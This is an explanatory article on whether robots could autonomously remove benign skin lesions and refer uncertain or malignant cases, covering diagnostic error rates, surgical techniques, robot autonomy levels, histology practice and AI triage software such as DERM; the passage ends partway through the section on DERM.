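# Autonomous removal of benign skin lesions by robots, and the referral of uncertain or malignant cases to clinicians

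## What removing a skin lesion involves and what a machine would have to do

A skin lesion is a growth or patch of skin that differs from the skin around it. Most lesions are benign (not cancer), and family doctors, nurses and dermatologists remove many of them in short procedures under local anaesthetic. An autonomous machine would examine the lesion and, if it is benign, remove it without a surgeon operating. It would refer the patient to a clinician if the lesion is malignant (cancer) or borderline, meaning that its appearance or tissue does not show clearly whether it is benign or malignant. As of December 2026, nobody has reported a machine that does all of this in patients, though separate systems do parts of it.

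### Benign lesions and the cancers they resemble

The common benign lesions include naevi, or moles, which are clusters of pigment-producing cells, usually brown and even in colour. A seborrhoeic keratosis is a waxy, warty plaque, brown to black, that looks stuck onto the skin. *A Solitary Seborrheic Keratosis Mimicking Malignant Melanoma*, a 2026 case report, gives a prevalence of nearly 100% in people over 60. A skin tag is a small soft growth, typically on a stalk. An epidermoid cyst is a sac under the surface, lined with skin cells and full of the keratin they shed. Warts are rough growths caused by a viral infection and may clear up without treatment.

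Most malignant skin lesions are one of three cancers. Basal cell carcinoma, the most common, often appears as a pearly bump or a scaly reddish patch. It rarely spreads to other organs, but it destroys surrounding tissue if untreated. Squamous cell carcinoma tends to appear on sun-exposed skin as a scaly patch, a firm red nodule or a sore that will not heal, and it spreads more readily than basal cell carcinoma. Melanoma starts in the pigment cells, can look like an ordinary mole early on, and is the most dangerous of the three.

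Doctors can often recognise a benign growth from the patient's account and the lesion's location and appearance (Shen-Wagner, Amidon and Carek, *Diagnosing Common Benign Skin Tumors*, 2024). Dermoscopy, which means examining the skin through a lit magnifying lens that shows structures below the surface, also helps. But benign and malignant lesions can look alike. The seborrhoeic keratosis in the 2026 case report looked like a melanoma. *Morphologic Mimickers of Seborrheic Keratoses* (Diep, Calame and Cohen, 2021) describes a man whose long-standing abdominal lesion had changed in colour and size. His doctors suspected a seborrhoeic keratosis, but examination under a microscope showed a squamous cell carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the top layer of the skin.

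Doctors disagree about whether some lesions are benign. A keratoacanthoma, for example, is a dome-shaped nodule with a central crater, and Shen-Wagner and colleagues warned that doctors can struggle to tell it from squamous cell carcinoma even with dermoscopy. *Common benign skin tumors*, a 2003 review for family doctors by Luba, Bangs and colleagues, noted that whether keratoacanthomas have malignant potential was controversial. The review advised taking a biopsy, a tissue sample examined under a microscope, of any lesion whose diagnosis is uncertain. Two decades later, Shen-Wagner and colleagues gave the same advice and extended it to lesions that change rapidly or uncharacteristically. A single photograph does not show change, so a machine would need earlier images or would have to ask the patient and interpret the answer.

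### Whether to remove the lesion at all

The first step in a minor skin procedure is deciding whether the lesion should be removed. Most benign lesions need no treatment, and the NHS, the UK's public health service, pays for removal only in certain circumstances. Its statutory guidance, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Removal of benign skin lesions*, last revised in December 2023, requires diagnostic certainty and at least one further reason, such as bleeding during ordinary activity, regular pain, a blocked field of vision, restricted joint movement, or infections that need two or more courses of antibiotics a year. Appearance alone does not usually qualify. NHS Scotland's *Benign skin lesion* guidance rules out removal of benign lesions that cause no functional impairment.

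Private clinics work differently. The *Skin lesion removal* page of Nuffield Health, a British private provider, offers the procedure for symptoms, diagnosis or cosmetic reasons. An autonomous machine should hand over any lesion that needs a diagnosis, which leaves people whose benign lesions bother them physically and people who dislike how their lesions look. The first group is kept small by design in a public system, but the second could be large in the private market. A cheap, quick machine might well enlarge it, leading to more removals of harmless lesions. The case for automation therefore depends a good deal on who is asking for the removal, and is weakest where the alternative is to do nothing.

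### The procedure in order

The next step is consent, for which the Academy's guidance asks patients to consider the benefits, the risks, the alternatives and what will happen if they do nothing. The risks of bleeding, infection and scarring are small, but a patient with a harmless lesion gains little from its removal to offset them.

The clinician then numbs the area, usually by injecting lidocaine, often mixed with adrenaline to narrow the blood vessels and reduce bleeding. Removing small skin tags with scissors often needs no anaesthetic, according to Consultant360's *Skin biopsy techniques*. According to The Hospitalist, a family doctor can do a deep shave within a standard 15-minute visit, given the anaesthetic, a sharp blade and something to stop the bleeding.

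The removal method depends on the lesion's type, depth and position. *Shave and Punch Biopsy for Skin Lesions* (Pickett, 2011) describes the main cutting techniques, and Luba and colleagues match techniques to benign lesions. The last column of the table concerns histology, the examination of removed tissue under a microscope, which is the usual reference standard for diagnosis.

| Technique | What the clinician does | Typical use | Tissue for histology |
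|---|---|---|---|
| Shave | Slices or snips off the raised part | Skin tags, seborrhoeic keratoses | Upper layers only |
| Deep shave (saucerisation) | Scoops out a shallow disc of skin | Flat or pigmented lesions | A thicker disc |
| Punch | Pushes a circular blade through the skin | Small lesions, or samples of larger ones | A full-thickness core |
| Ellipse | Cuts out a spindle-shaped piece and stitches the gap | Cysts, deeper lumps, suspicious lesions | The lesion with normal skin around it |
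| Curettage | Scrapes the lesion off, then usually burns the base | Superficial growths such as seborrhoeic keratoses | Damaged fragments |
| Freezing (cryotherapy) | Freezes the lesion, commonly with liquid nitrogen | Skin tags, seborrhoeic keratoses, warts | None |
| Laser or electrical burning | Destroys the tissue with heat | Cherry angiomas (small red growths of blood vessels) | None |

Freezing, laser treatment and burning destroy the lesion, leaving no intact tissue to examine under a microscope. They also seem the easiest techniques to automate, because the machine need not grip the lesion, cut beneath it or close a wound. An engineer who chose them for their simplicity would therefore give up the microscopic check on the diagnosis. For cysts, *Diagnosing Common Benign Skin Tumors* (Higgins, Maher and Douglas, 2015) advises removing the cyst wall along with the cyst, so a robot would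 have to follow a thin, soft boundary that it cannot see from the surface.

After the cut, the clinician stops the bleeding. For a shave, they use aluminium chloride or an electrosurgical instrument, and the wound generally heals without stitches. A punch hole may need one or two stitches, with finer thread on the face, and *Punch Biopsy of the Skin* notes that stitching generally controls the bleeding. An ellipse needs a line of stitches.

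The specimen goes to a laboratory, and the result comes back after the patient has gone home. If the lesion is cancerous, further surgery usually follows, often to remove a wider margin of normal tissue around and beneath it. Follow-up also includes removing stitches and checking for infection. Each result must be matched to the right patient and lesion, and someone must act on it, so a machine that lost track of its specimens would be dangerous even if it cut perfectly.

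### How often a cleared lesion is cancer

In the NHS, assessing skin lesions is a greater strain than removing them. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that dermatology services in the UK receive 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care. About 60% of these (roughly 720,000) are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of the urgent referrals (roughly 43,000) prove to be cancer. Specialists are also scarce. NICE cites a 2021 report that counted 659 consultant dermatologists in the NHS in England and 159 full-time vacancies. A robot that only removed lesions would do little to shorten the queue, because these patients are waiting for a diagnosis.

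Two figures describe how well a person or a program sorts lesions. Sensitivity is the share of cancers correctly flagged. Specificity is the share of benign lesions correctly cleared, where a cleared lesion is one that the system judges safe to handle without a clinician's review. A patient whose lesion the system has cleared will care more about another number, the chance that it is cancer all the same. This is the residual cancer risk, the share of cleared lesions that are in fact malignant (statisticians would call it one minus the negative predictive value). It depends on sensitivity, on specificity, and on how common cancer is among the people who come through the door:

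residual cancer risk = p(1 − sensitivity) ÷ [p(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

Here p is the share of all assessed lesions that are malignant. Suppose a program with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50% (invented figures) assesses 1,000 urgent referrals with one lesion each, 60 of them cancers. It flags 57 cancers and misses 3, and it clears 470 of the 940 benign lesions. So 3 of the 473 cleared lesions are malignant, about 1 in 160, and clinicians still have to see the other 527 patients. If the same program is used in a cosmetic clinic where 1 lesion in 200 is malignant, the residual risk falls to about 1 in 2,000. A safety figure from one clinic therefore does not apply to another with different patients. The comparison assumes that sensitivity stays the same, which it may not if the cancers in a cosmetic clinic are earlier and subtler.

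### Levels of autonomy

Engineers and surgeons grade surgical robots by how much the machine decides and does itself. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 records and identified 49 surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2015 to 2023. Their paper, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classifies these robots on a five-level scale. The descriptions of the levels below draw on that paper and on the plain-language version in Petrella and Rizzo's *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026).

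| Level | Division of work | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement | 42 (86%) |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out a preset action under the surgeon's supervision | 4 (8%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot draws up a plan for the individual patient; the surgeon approves it and watches the robot carry it out | 3 (6%) |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot does a complete procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 |
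| 5, full autonomy | The robot operates with no human involved | 0 |

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, argue that the upper levels are no longer hypothetical. They place laser eye surgery at level 4 on a six-level scale. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence under supervision. They also place bone-milling robots at level 4, although Lee and colleagues had graded one at level 3. The grades differ because Gumbs and colleagues consider whether a hand or a machine alters the tissue, while Lee and colleagues give more weight to who decides the plan.

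For skin lesions the second question matters more. Before laser eye surgery starts, a surgeon has already decided that the patient should have the operation. The skin machine would have to make that decision itself, and a mistake could leave part of a cancer under the scar. Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that the autonomy in their examples may be programmed rather than learned. This helps reconcile their argument with Petrella and Rizzo, who wrote in January 2026 that nobody had reported a clinical study of autonomous surgical AI in human patients.

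A machine that diagnosed and removed benign lesions by itself would be at level 4 on the scale that Lee and colleagues used (at level 5 there would be no clinician to refer cases to). The level is a poor guide to danger, though, because risk depends on the procedure, as Lee and colleagues caution. Snipping a skin tag at level 4 could easily be safer than steering a catheter towards the heart at level 2.

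### How near existing machines come

The cleared robot closest to the task is ARTAS, one of the three at level 3, which harvests hair follicles from the scalp for transplant. It tracks each follicle by camera and adjusts for the patient's movement. *Robotic Horizons in Plastic Surgery* (2026) calls hair restoration the most developed use of robotics in aesthetic surgery, but notes that ARTAS is costly and slower than a skilled manual team. ARTAS does not have to rule out cancer before it operates, and neither does a laser hair-removal robot that Lim and colleagues built in 2014, which *Technological Integration in Aesthetic Practice* (2026) lists with a positioning error of about 1 mm.

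Other systems each do only part of this job. In a pathway of 8,391 patients, software at two hospital sites discharged patients with benign lesions without a clinician's review, as HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reported in October. A robot called Swan photographs the whole skin at dermoscopic detail, as HospiMedica's *Automated Robotic Imaging System Enhances Full-Body Skin Cancer Screening* describes, but it does not provide treatment. Robots have autonomously removed tumours from animal tissue and artificial models. *TumorMap* (2025) reports laser removal in mice without human intervention, and *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) counts only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a complete tumour mass. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a July 2026 roadmap, covers five surgical fields, but skin is not one of them.

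### The chain and where it can end

A complete system would have to carry out the steps in a fixed order. It would take a history and images, estimate the probability of cancer, and check that there is a reason to remove the lesion and that the patient agrees. It would then numb the skin, remove the lesion, stop the bleeding, close the wound if necessary, send the tissue for testing and follow up the result.

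A case can leave this chain at several points. The system may find a benign lesion that needs no treatment and leave it alone, which should happen often under the NHS's criteria. It may defer to a clinician before cutting, either because the estimated probability of malignancy is above a set limit, the deferral threshold, or because the images are too poor to judge. It may treat the lesion and finish. It may have to stop midway because the patient moves or bleeds heavily, or because the tissue underneath looks abnormal, and a clinician then has to deal with an open wound as well as a doubtful diagnosis. If the procedure goes smoothly and the machine keeps the tissue, the laboratory may still find cancer some days later, and the patient then has to come back.

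## How often doctors remove an unrecognised cancer, and why the tissue is examined

Doctors sometimes remove a growth they believe is benign and learn from the laboratory that it was cancer. A machine's error rate would mean little without the doctors' rate for comparison. Most of the evidence comes from studies of general practitioners (GPs, the British and Irish term for family doctors) that compared the GP's diagnosis before the operation with the pathologist's afterwards.

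### The MiSTIC trial

*A prospective randomised comparison of minor surgery in primary and secondary care* (George, Pockney and colleagues, 2008) reports the Minor Surgery Trial in the Community (MiSTIC), which tested whether GPs operate as well as hospital doctors. Eighty-two GPs in southern England enrolled 568 patients from 2000 to 2002, choosing those they felt able to treat themselves or pass to a colleague in general practice. For each patient, the GP opened a sealed envelope containing a random assignment to surgery in general practice or in hospital, with 284 patients in each group. The trial excluded freezing and cautery.

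The patients had 705 lesions. Some lesions fell off, some patients needed only reassurance or did not turn up, and a few lesions were ingrowing toenails, which left 637 skin procedures. After repeated searches of laboratory and GP records, the researchers found a histology report for 491 of these (77%). Thirty-six of the 491 (7%) were malignant or pre-malignant: 26 basal cell carcinomas, 5 squamous cell carcinomas, 2 melanomas and 3 cases of Bowen's disease (squamous cell carcinoma in situ).

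*Recognition of skin malignancy by general practitioners* (Pockney, Primrose and colleagues, 2009) compared the working diagnosis each GP wrote down before surgery with the diagnosis from examining the removed tissue, for 488 lesions.

| | Histology: malignant or pre-malignant | Histology: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP's diagnosis: malignant | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| GP's diagnosis: benign | 12 | 416 | 428 |
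| Total | 36 | 452 | 488 |

The GPs recognised 24 of the 36 cancers, a sensitivity of 66.7% (95% confidence interval 50% to 80%), and their specificity was 92%. Of the 428 lesions they called benign, 12 (2.8%) were cancers. This percentage is the human equivalent of a machine's residual cancer risk.

Both melanomas were among the 12. One GP had recorded the first as a dermatofibroma, a firm, harmless nodule, and another had described the second only as a "red lesion". GPs suspected melanoma in four other lesions, but none of them was melanoma. Two melanomas are far too few to give a reliable rate. Hospital doctors also withdrew two other cancers from the trial because they were unsuitable for a minor surgery clinic. One was a large melanoma that the patient had already shown to doctors more than once.

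The count of 12 is probably too low, since 146 procedures have no histology report. The reports are not missing at random. They are missing for 38 of the 138 lesions that GPs took for seborrhoeic keratoses and 22 of the 150 they took for moles, and a melanoma can be mistaken for either. If cancer was as common among the lesions without reports as among the examined lesions that GPs called benign, about four more cancers went unnoticed.

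George and colleagues also checked whether the surgeon had removed the whole cancer. Hospital doctors had done so in 15 of 20 cases and GPs in 7 of 16, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.056). This result is fragile, because the difference becomes significant (p = 0.034) if one adds two cancers that the hospital referred for specialist surgery and assumes that the specialists removed them completely.

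In a smaller comparison from the same data, GPs completely removed 6 of the 11 cancers they had recognised but only 1 of the 5 they had not. The numbers are too small to rule out chance (p = 0.31), but the difference is plausible, because a surgeon who expects a harmless growth has little reason to cut a wide margin around it. This comparison matters more for an autonomous machine, which would refer the cancers it recognised, so any cancer it removed would be one it had not recognised.

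### Why other series give different figures

*Value of histopathologic analysis of skin excisions by GPs* (Buis, Chorus and van Diest, 2005) reviewed 4,595 consecutive specimens that Dutch GPs had sent to a laboratory. The GPs had thought 4,436 of them were benign, and 134 of those (3.0%) were malignant or pre-malignant. The error rate was almost the same as in MiSTIC, but the Dutch GPs' sensitivity was only 38%.

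In *Minor surgery in general practice in Ireland*, ní Riain, Maguire and Collins (2020) followed 24 GPs through six months of surgery in 2016. The GPs suspected 85% of the malignancies, but 40 of the 696 lesions they called benign (5.7%) were malignant or pre-malignant, twice the MiSTIC rate.

The better diagnosticians have the higher residual risk because cancer was much more common among their specimens. To remove that effect, the last column of the table applies the formula from the previous section to each group's sensitivity and specificity, assuming that 7.4% of lesions were malignant in every group, as in MiSTIC.

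| Series | Lesions compared | Malignant or pre-malignant | Sensitivity | Specificity | Called benign but malignant | The same, at a cancer rate of 7.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiSTIC, Pockney and colleagues | 488 | 36 (7.4%) | 67% | 92% | 12 of 428 (2.8%) | 2.8% |
| Netherlands, Buis and colleagues | 4,595 | 215 (4.7%) | 38% | 98% | 134 of 4,436 (3.0%) | 4.8% |
| Ireland, ní Riain and colleagues | 1,016 | 268 (26.4%) | 85% | 88% | 40 of 696 (5.7%) | 1.3% |

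On a like-for-like comparison, the Irish GPs miss about half as many cancers as the MiSTIC GPs, and the Dutch GPs miss the most. Some of the difference is due to skill. For the Irish study, ní Riain and colleagues chose 24 GPs from 72 applicants, required at least 50 procedures in the previous six months, and warned that the group does not represent Irish GPs as a whole. MiSTIC was open to any willing GP in the area.

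The rest probably comes from how the lesions were selected. A GP who recognises a cancer may refer the patient at once, so that lesion is not counted in a study of GP surgery. The Dutch GPs suspected cancer in only 159 of their specimens (3.5%), compared with 31% for the Irish GPs. If Dutch GPs sent the obvious cancers to hospital and cut out the rest, their 38% covers only the hard cases and understates how well they recognise cancer in general. Pockney and colleagues allowed for a similar effect in their own trial, whose setting they called highly artificial.

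An audit of more than 6,000 procedures by British GPs is consistent with the Irish study. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that GPs with a special interest in dermatology correctly identified 93% of malignancies and GPs under hospital supervision 91%, while those operating in their own practices identified 69%. That last figure is close to MiSTIC's 67%, although Jonathan Botting, who designed the audit, argued that GPs without specialist training are far more skilled than the evidence behind the national guidance suggests. Better recognition seems to come with training and supervision.

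### What specialists miss

Specialists recognise skin cancer better than GPs do, but the gap depends on the type of cancer. Pockney and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the lowest reported sensitivity for melanoma was 81% among dermatologists and 41% among primary care doctors. They also cite an Australian comparison of doctors at skin cancer clinics with ordinary GPs. Sensitivity was 94% and 91% respectively for skin cancer overall, but 60% and 29% for melanoma. Basal cell carcinomas are so common that recognising them can keep overall sensitivity high even when many melanomas are missed, and the same could be true of a machine.

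Doctors fail to recognise some skin cancers even in people who are closely monitored. *Skin cancer excisions and histopathology outcomes when following a contemporary population‐based cohort* describes volunteers whom a dermatology research centre followed with three-dimensional whole-body photographs. Among 138 lesions that were removed or biopsied, clinical diagnosis had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 74%, and 8 of the 77 lesions diagnosed as benign (10%) were malignant. A third of the 138 lesions were cancers, so the 10% rate is a poor guide to ordinary practice.

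Rates are lower when the lesions are easier to diagnose or better sorted. *Metastasis of a Malignant Melanoma 2 Years after Carbon Dioxide Laser Treatment* (Gottschaller, Hohenleutner and Landthaler, 2006) cites two German series of shaved moles, in which 4 of 661 and 2 of 410 turned out to be melanomas, or roughly 1 in 180 overall. *Is it Necessary to Send Clinically Diagnosed Benign Skin and Subcutaneous Lesions* reports 6 malignancies (0.33%) among 1,815 lesions that doctors in a surgical department had thought benign. These lesions were mostly fatty lumps and cysts, and the patients' average age was 40.

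The human error rate that a machine would have to beat depends on the type of lesion. It is near 3% for mixed lesions that GPs think benign, about 0.6% for moles in the German series, and perhaps 0.3% for lumps under the skin. A machine with a residual cancer risk of 1% would be better than the first rate but worse than the other two.

### Infection, bleeding and scarring

Published complication rates for minor skin surgery vary even more than the diagnostic figures, largely because researchers count different things. In the published analysis of MiSTIC, 19.2% of the GPs' patients and 12.0% of the hospital patients were counted as having a wound infection, and 24.5% and 20.2% as having bleeding. George and colleagues inflated these rates by counting every missing answer as the worst outcome, and 33 of the GPs' patients and 19 of the hospital patients had returned no questionnaire. Without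 those patients, about 7% and 5% reported an infection, and most of the gap between the two groups disappears.

ní Riain and colleagues recorded complications after only 0.9% of 4,243 procedures. That total includes joint injections and the drawing of blood to treat iron overload. For full-thickness excisions of skin the rate was 2.7% (20 of 738), against 0.7% for shaves, punches and other small biopsies and 0.7% for freezing. The GPs noted only what patients reported to them within a month. In the British audit, as Pulse reported, the GPs themselves recorded major complications after 0.7% of operations and minor ones after 1.3%, within two months.

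Data from the 2020s show the same spread:

- Morioka, Tamura and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical Site Infection Following Dermatologic and Plastic Surgery in an Office Setting*, searched the charts of a Tokyo clinic and found 7 infections in 8,742 procedures (0.08%). The rate was 0.06% for simple closures and 1.42% for complex ones.
- A study of simple excisions at several Japanese centres, *Postoperative Complications and Risk Factors in Skin Tumor Excision With Simple Suturing*, found infection in 2.9% and cites a meta-analysis with a range of 0.96% to 8.70%.
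- Lyle, Vy and colleagues (2024), in *Defect size and surgical site are key predictors of surgical site infection*, give 0.7% to 4% as the usual range in skin surgery.
- In *Association between postoperative silver sulfadiazine dressings and surgical site infection*, a 2026 comparison of dressings after skin cancer surgery, 18% of the 400 patients with ordinary dressings had an infection on the third day. The researchers counted any wound of grade II or above on a standard scale, a grade that redness with other signs of inflammation is enough to reach.

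The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. Greater skill among surgeons in Tokyo would not explain a difference that large. A manufacturer could make a robot look safer than a GP by comparing a chart review of the robot's patients with MiSTIC's questionnaires. A fair comparison needs to ask patients about infection and use the same definition on the same day after surgery.

Infection rates also vary by body site. *Evidence from Clinical Studies Related to Dermatologic Surgeries for Skin Cancer*, a 2022 review, lists the lips, ears, groin and lower legs as places where infection is more frequent. A robot that treated only backs and upper arms would therefore have an advantage in infection rates over doctors who treat all parts of the body.

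The best evidence on scars is again MiSTIC, whose main outcome was wound appearance. Two assessors who did not know who had operated scored photographs taken six to eight weeks after surgery on a 100-point scale. Hospital wounds averaged 61 and GP wounds 56. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of about 6 points would matter to patients. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.9 to 10, so the trial did not settle whether the hospital's advantage was important. Patients in the two groups were about equally satisfied with their wounds. On a separate checklist covering scar width, distortion and inflammation, only 19% of hospital wounds and 13% of GP wounds got full marks from both assessors, with missing photographs again counted as failures. These results are modest, and a robot that cuts and stitches evenly might do at least as well.

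### What a pathologist needs

Histology catches cancers that the doctor did not recognise, but only if the pathologist receives intact tissue that includes the base of the lesion and represents the whole of it. A sample from the wrong part can mislead. Freeman, Gates and Ahronowitz (2026), in *Decade Growing in Plain Sight*, describe a woman in her sixties with a brown plaque nearly 7 cm across on her calf. Two partial biopsies had shown benign lentigo, a harmless flat brown mark, but a broader biopsy then showed an invasive melanoma.

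The report on that biopsy gave the melanoma's thickness as "at least 1.0 mm". Pathologists often write "at least" when the sample is incomplete. They measure a melanoma's thickness, called the Breslow thickness, from near the skin surface down to the deepest cancer cell. It is the main guide to how dangerous the cancer is, and it helps surgeons decide how much more skin to remove and whether to test the lymph nodes. If a shave passes through the tumour instead of beneath it, the pathologist can measure only as far as the cut. The deeper part stays in the patient, and scar tissue forms around it as the wound heals, so a later specimen may not give the missing depth either. A melanoma reported as at least 0.6 mm thick might be 0.7 mm or 2 mm, which would be treated differently.

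For pigmented lesions, the robot should cut beneath the whole lesion, as a deep shave or an ellipse does, even though this leaves a larger wound. A shallow shave would be simpler but can leave the base of the lesion behind. Curettage poses a similar problem, because a pathologist who receives scraped fragments may be able to identify the cancer but can seldom tell how deep it went or whether any remains.

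The pathologist also reports the margin. Ní Riain and colleagues followed the Royal College of Pathologists in treating a margin of 1 mm or less as inadequate. Of the 93 excised cancers with a measured margin, 16 had an inadequate one. The GPs' records gave no margin for another 24. Examining the tissue is therefore an imperfect safeguard, even when the doctors are selected and experienced.

### Melanomas treated by laser or freezing

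Gottschaller and colleagues described a 64-year-old woman with a brown mark on her cheek. Her dermatologist diagnosed a harmless lentigo and vaporised it with a carbon dioxide laser over several sessions, without a biopsy. Three years later surgeons removed a lump from her parotid, the salivary gland in front of the ear, and it was a melanoma metastasis. Biopsies of the treated skin showed only scar. Her doctors could not find the original tumour, so they could not measure how thick it had been.

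Gottschaller and colleagues listed ten earlier patients in whom doctors found melanoma a few months to 11 years after laser treatment. *Melanoma diagnosed in lesions previously treated by laser therapy* (2016) adds 11 patients from one hospital department between 2007 and 2014. Nine had no histology before the laser. Four developed stage IV disease, in which the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body, and at least one died of it. The other two of the 11 had a biopsy first that showed a benign lesion, so a small sample taken before laser treatment lowers the risk but does not eliminate it.

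Treatment can also hide the cancer from the next doctor. *Accelerated Use of Non-Surgical Techniques for Nevi Removal* describes an 18-year-old woman whose neck lesion grew back within months of laser treatment. A doctor mistook the regrowth for an overgrown scar and injected steroids twice. When surgeons removed it, it was a melanoma 7.8 mm thick. *The dangers of non-medical laser therapy for pigmented lesions* (Bala, Pan and Nixon, 2017) reports a case from Australia in which a cosmetic clinic lasered a growing brown patch on a nurse's cheek without examining it by dermoscopy. The colour cleared completely but came back over the next 12 months, and a biopsy showed lentigo maligna, a melanoma still confined to the top layer of the skin.

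Freezing may be a more common error than laser treatment, though it receives less attention. In *Lentigo maligna melanoma with a history of cosmetic treatment*, Hibler, Connolly and colleagues reviewed ten years of patients with lentigo maligna. According to Dermatology Times, 37 of 503 (7.4%) had already had cosmetic treatment of the same lesion. Of those 37, 73% had been treated with freezing and 29.7% with laser, including some who had both.

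A rule against destroying pigmented lesions would not prevent every such case. *Amelanotic Melanoma Treated as Fungal Infection for Years* describes a melanoma with almost no pigment, which looked like a pink-white plaque on a woman's arm. Doctors treated it as a fungal infection, then as eczema, and also froze it because they thought it was a sun-damaged patch. They didn't take a biopsy until five years had passed.

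Bala and colleagues note that nobody has proved that lasers cause melanoma, though these cases raise the possibility. Gottschaller and colleagues thought that most of the lesions had been melanomas from the start, but could not rule out that the laser had caused progression in a few patients. *Desmoplastic Melanoma Arising after 1,064 nm q-Switched Nd:YAG Laser* adds another possible explanation, that a biopsy missed the malignant part. The explanation makes little difference to the design of a machine, because the harm from delayed diagnosis is enough to justify caution.

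The case reports also cannot give a rate, because they start from patients with melanoma and look back, and nobody has counted the people whose brown marks a laser removed without trouble. Hibler and colleagues found that 7.4% of their lentigo maligna patients had had cosmetic treatment, but the share of cosmetic treatments performed on a lentigo maligna must be far smaller.

A separate objection to lasering moles holds even when the diagnosis is right. Gottschaller and colleagues note that one common type of laser reaches only about 0.4 mm into the skin. Nests of mole cells often survive below that depth, and the pigment then tends to return. Under the microscope, the regrowth can resemble melanoma so closely that even trained pathologists struggle to tell the two apart. Ramm-Fischer (2023), reporting from a Swiss laser congress in *Lasertherapie Pigmentierte Naevi ein No Go fuer Laser*,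 adds that doctors cannot reliably monitor what is left of the mole for later cancer.

Destructive removal is still appropriate for some lesions. ní Riain and colleagues judged 71 full-thickness excisions of warts, skin tags and seborrhoeic keratoses, 8% of those they could assess, as possibly inappropriate because freezing, cautery or curettage would have been enough. Cutting out every lesion to get a specimen leaves people with harmless growths with larger scars. For tattoo removal, *Tattoo Pigment In Situ as a Determinant of Laser Treatment Response* (2026) requires histology of any lesion of uncertain nature before laser treatment, and the same limit is sensible here. A machine that only destroys tissue would need a nearly certain diagnosis every time, but less certainty would be needed if it first shaved off the lesion for the laboratory and then treated the base.

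### Whether every specimen should go to the laboratory

Most doctors accept that a suspicious lesion needs histology, but they disagree about whether a skin tag or cyst that looks entirely ordinary needs it too. The argument grew fierce in Britain after 1990, when a new contract began paying GPs a fee for each minor operation, as Pockney and colleagues recount. The title of a 1997 paper in the *British Medical Journal* asked whether examining the tissue was always necessary, and one reply the following year was subtitled "Even specialists get the clinical diagnosis wrong".

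Many specimens never reach a pathologist. According to *Value of histopathologic analysis of subcutis excisions by general practitioners* (Buis, Verweij and van Diest, 2007), only about 60% of GP skin excisions do. In MiSTIC, the researchers could trace a pathology report for 70% of the GPs' procedures and 84% of the hospital's. The Irish GPs sent 83.8% of the specimens they should have sent, including 96.7% of full-thickness excisions but only 29.3% of curettings. The surgical department with the 0.33% malignancy rate sent fewer than half of its 3,800 lesions.

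The argument for selective testing is that examining every specimen costs money and takes up pathologists' limited time, but finds few cancers. At a rate of 0.33%, a laboratory examines about 300 specimens to find one unexpected malignancy. The consultant who decides whether to send a specimen may also have to pay for the test from their own clinical budget, as George and colleagues found when they tried to extend their trial to Portsmouth.

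The yield among GPs' patients is much higher, though. The Dutch laboratory found an unexpected malignancy or pre-malignancy in about 1 of every 33 specimens that GPs had thought benign, and Buis, Chorus and van Diest concluded that GPs must send all skin excisions for histology. George and colleagues raised the same policy as one way to keep minor surgery safely in general practice, where a procedure cost about £450, compared with £1,222 in hospital.

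Type of lesion is probably a better basis than age for exempting specimens from examination, and a plain skin tag on a stalk is the most defensible exemption. In the Dutch series, only 0.9% of specimens from patients under 40 were malignant or pre-malignant, compared with 9.2% from older patients, so a health service could save money by examining only the older group's specimens. But this would miss some cancers in younger patients, which can be fatal. *Accelerated Use of Non-Surgical Techniques for Nevi Removal* describes a 30-year-old man whose surgeon removed a neck lesion for cosmetic reasons, judged it benign and did not send it for examination. Two years later he had melanoma in his lymph nodes and lungs, and he died after a year of treatment. The 0.9% figure is also an average across lesions with different risks, such as cysts and moles.

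An autonomous machine in a cosmetic clinic would strengthen the cost argument against routine histology, because cancer would be rarer among its patients than in any of these series. In the hypothetical program from the previous section, a laboratory would examine about 2,000 specimens for each cancer it found. Every specimen should still be examined until a machine has a long record, because that estimate assumes a sensitivity that can be checked only by histology of the lesions the machine called benign. For a patient whose lesion was a melanoma, the report may also arrive while further surgery can still cure it.

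## Sorting benign from suspicious lesions by image

Software already decides in routine care whether a lesion looks benign. The best-documented example is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a program that the London company Skin Analytics supplies to NHS hospitals. DERM analyses dermoscopic photographs of lesions that GPs have referred as possible cancers. At some hospitals in England, it discharges patients whose lesions it classes as benign, without a clinician reviewing the decision. However, the accuracy studies included only people with a lesion that a doctor had found suspicious. None tested DERM on people who had asked for a lesion to be removed, or used its "benign" label as grounds to operate.

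### From photograph to decision

A healthcare assistant or medical photographer takes the picture with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens attachment. A separate program then rejects pictures that are blurred, too dark or not dermoscopic. In the DERM-005 trial, 837 of 843 pictures (99.3%) passed this check, and taking the pictures took about a minute (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*). Unsuitable images seem to be more common in routine clinics. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions to go through DERM at a dermatology department in North West England, and 208 (17%) had images unsuitable for analysis.

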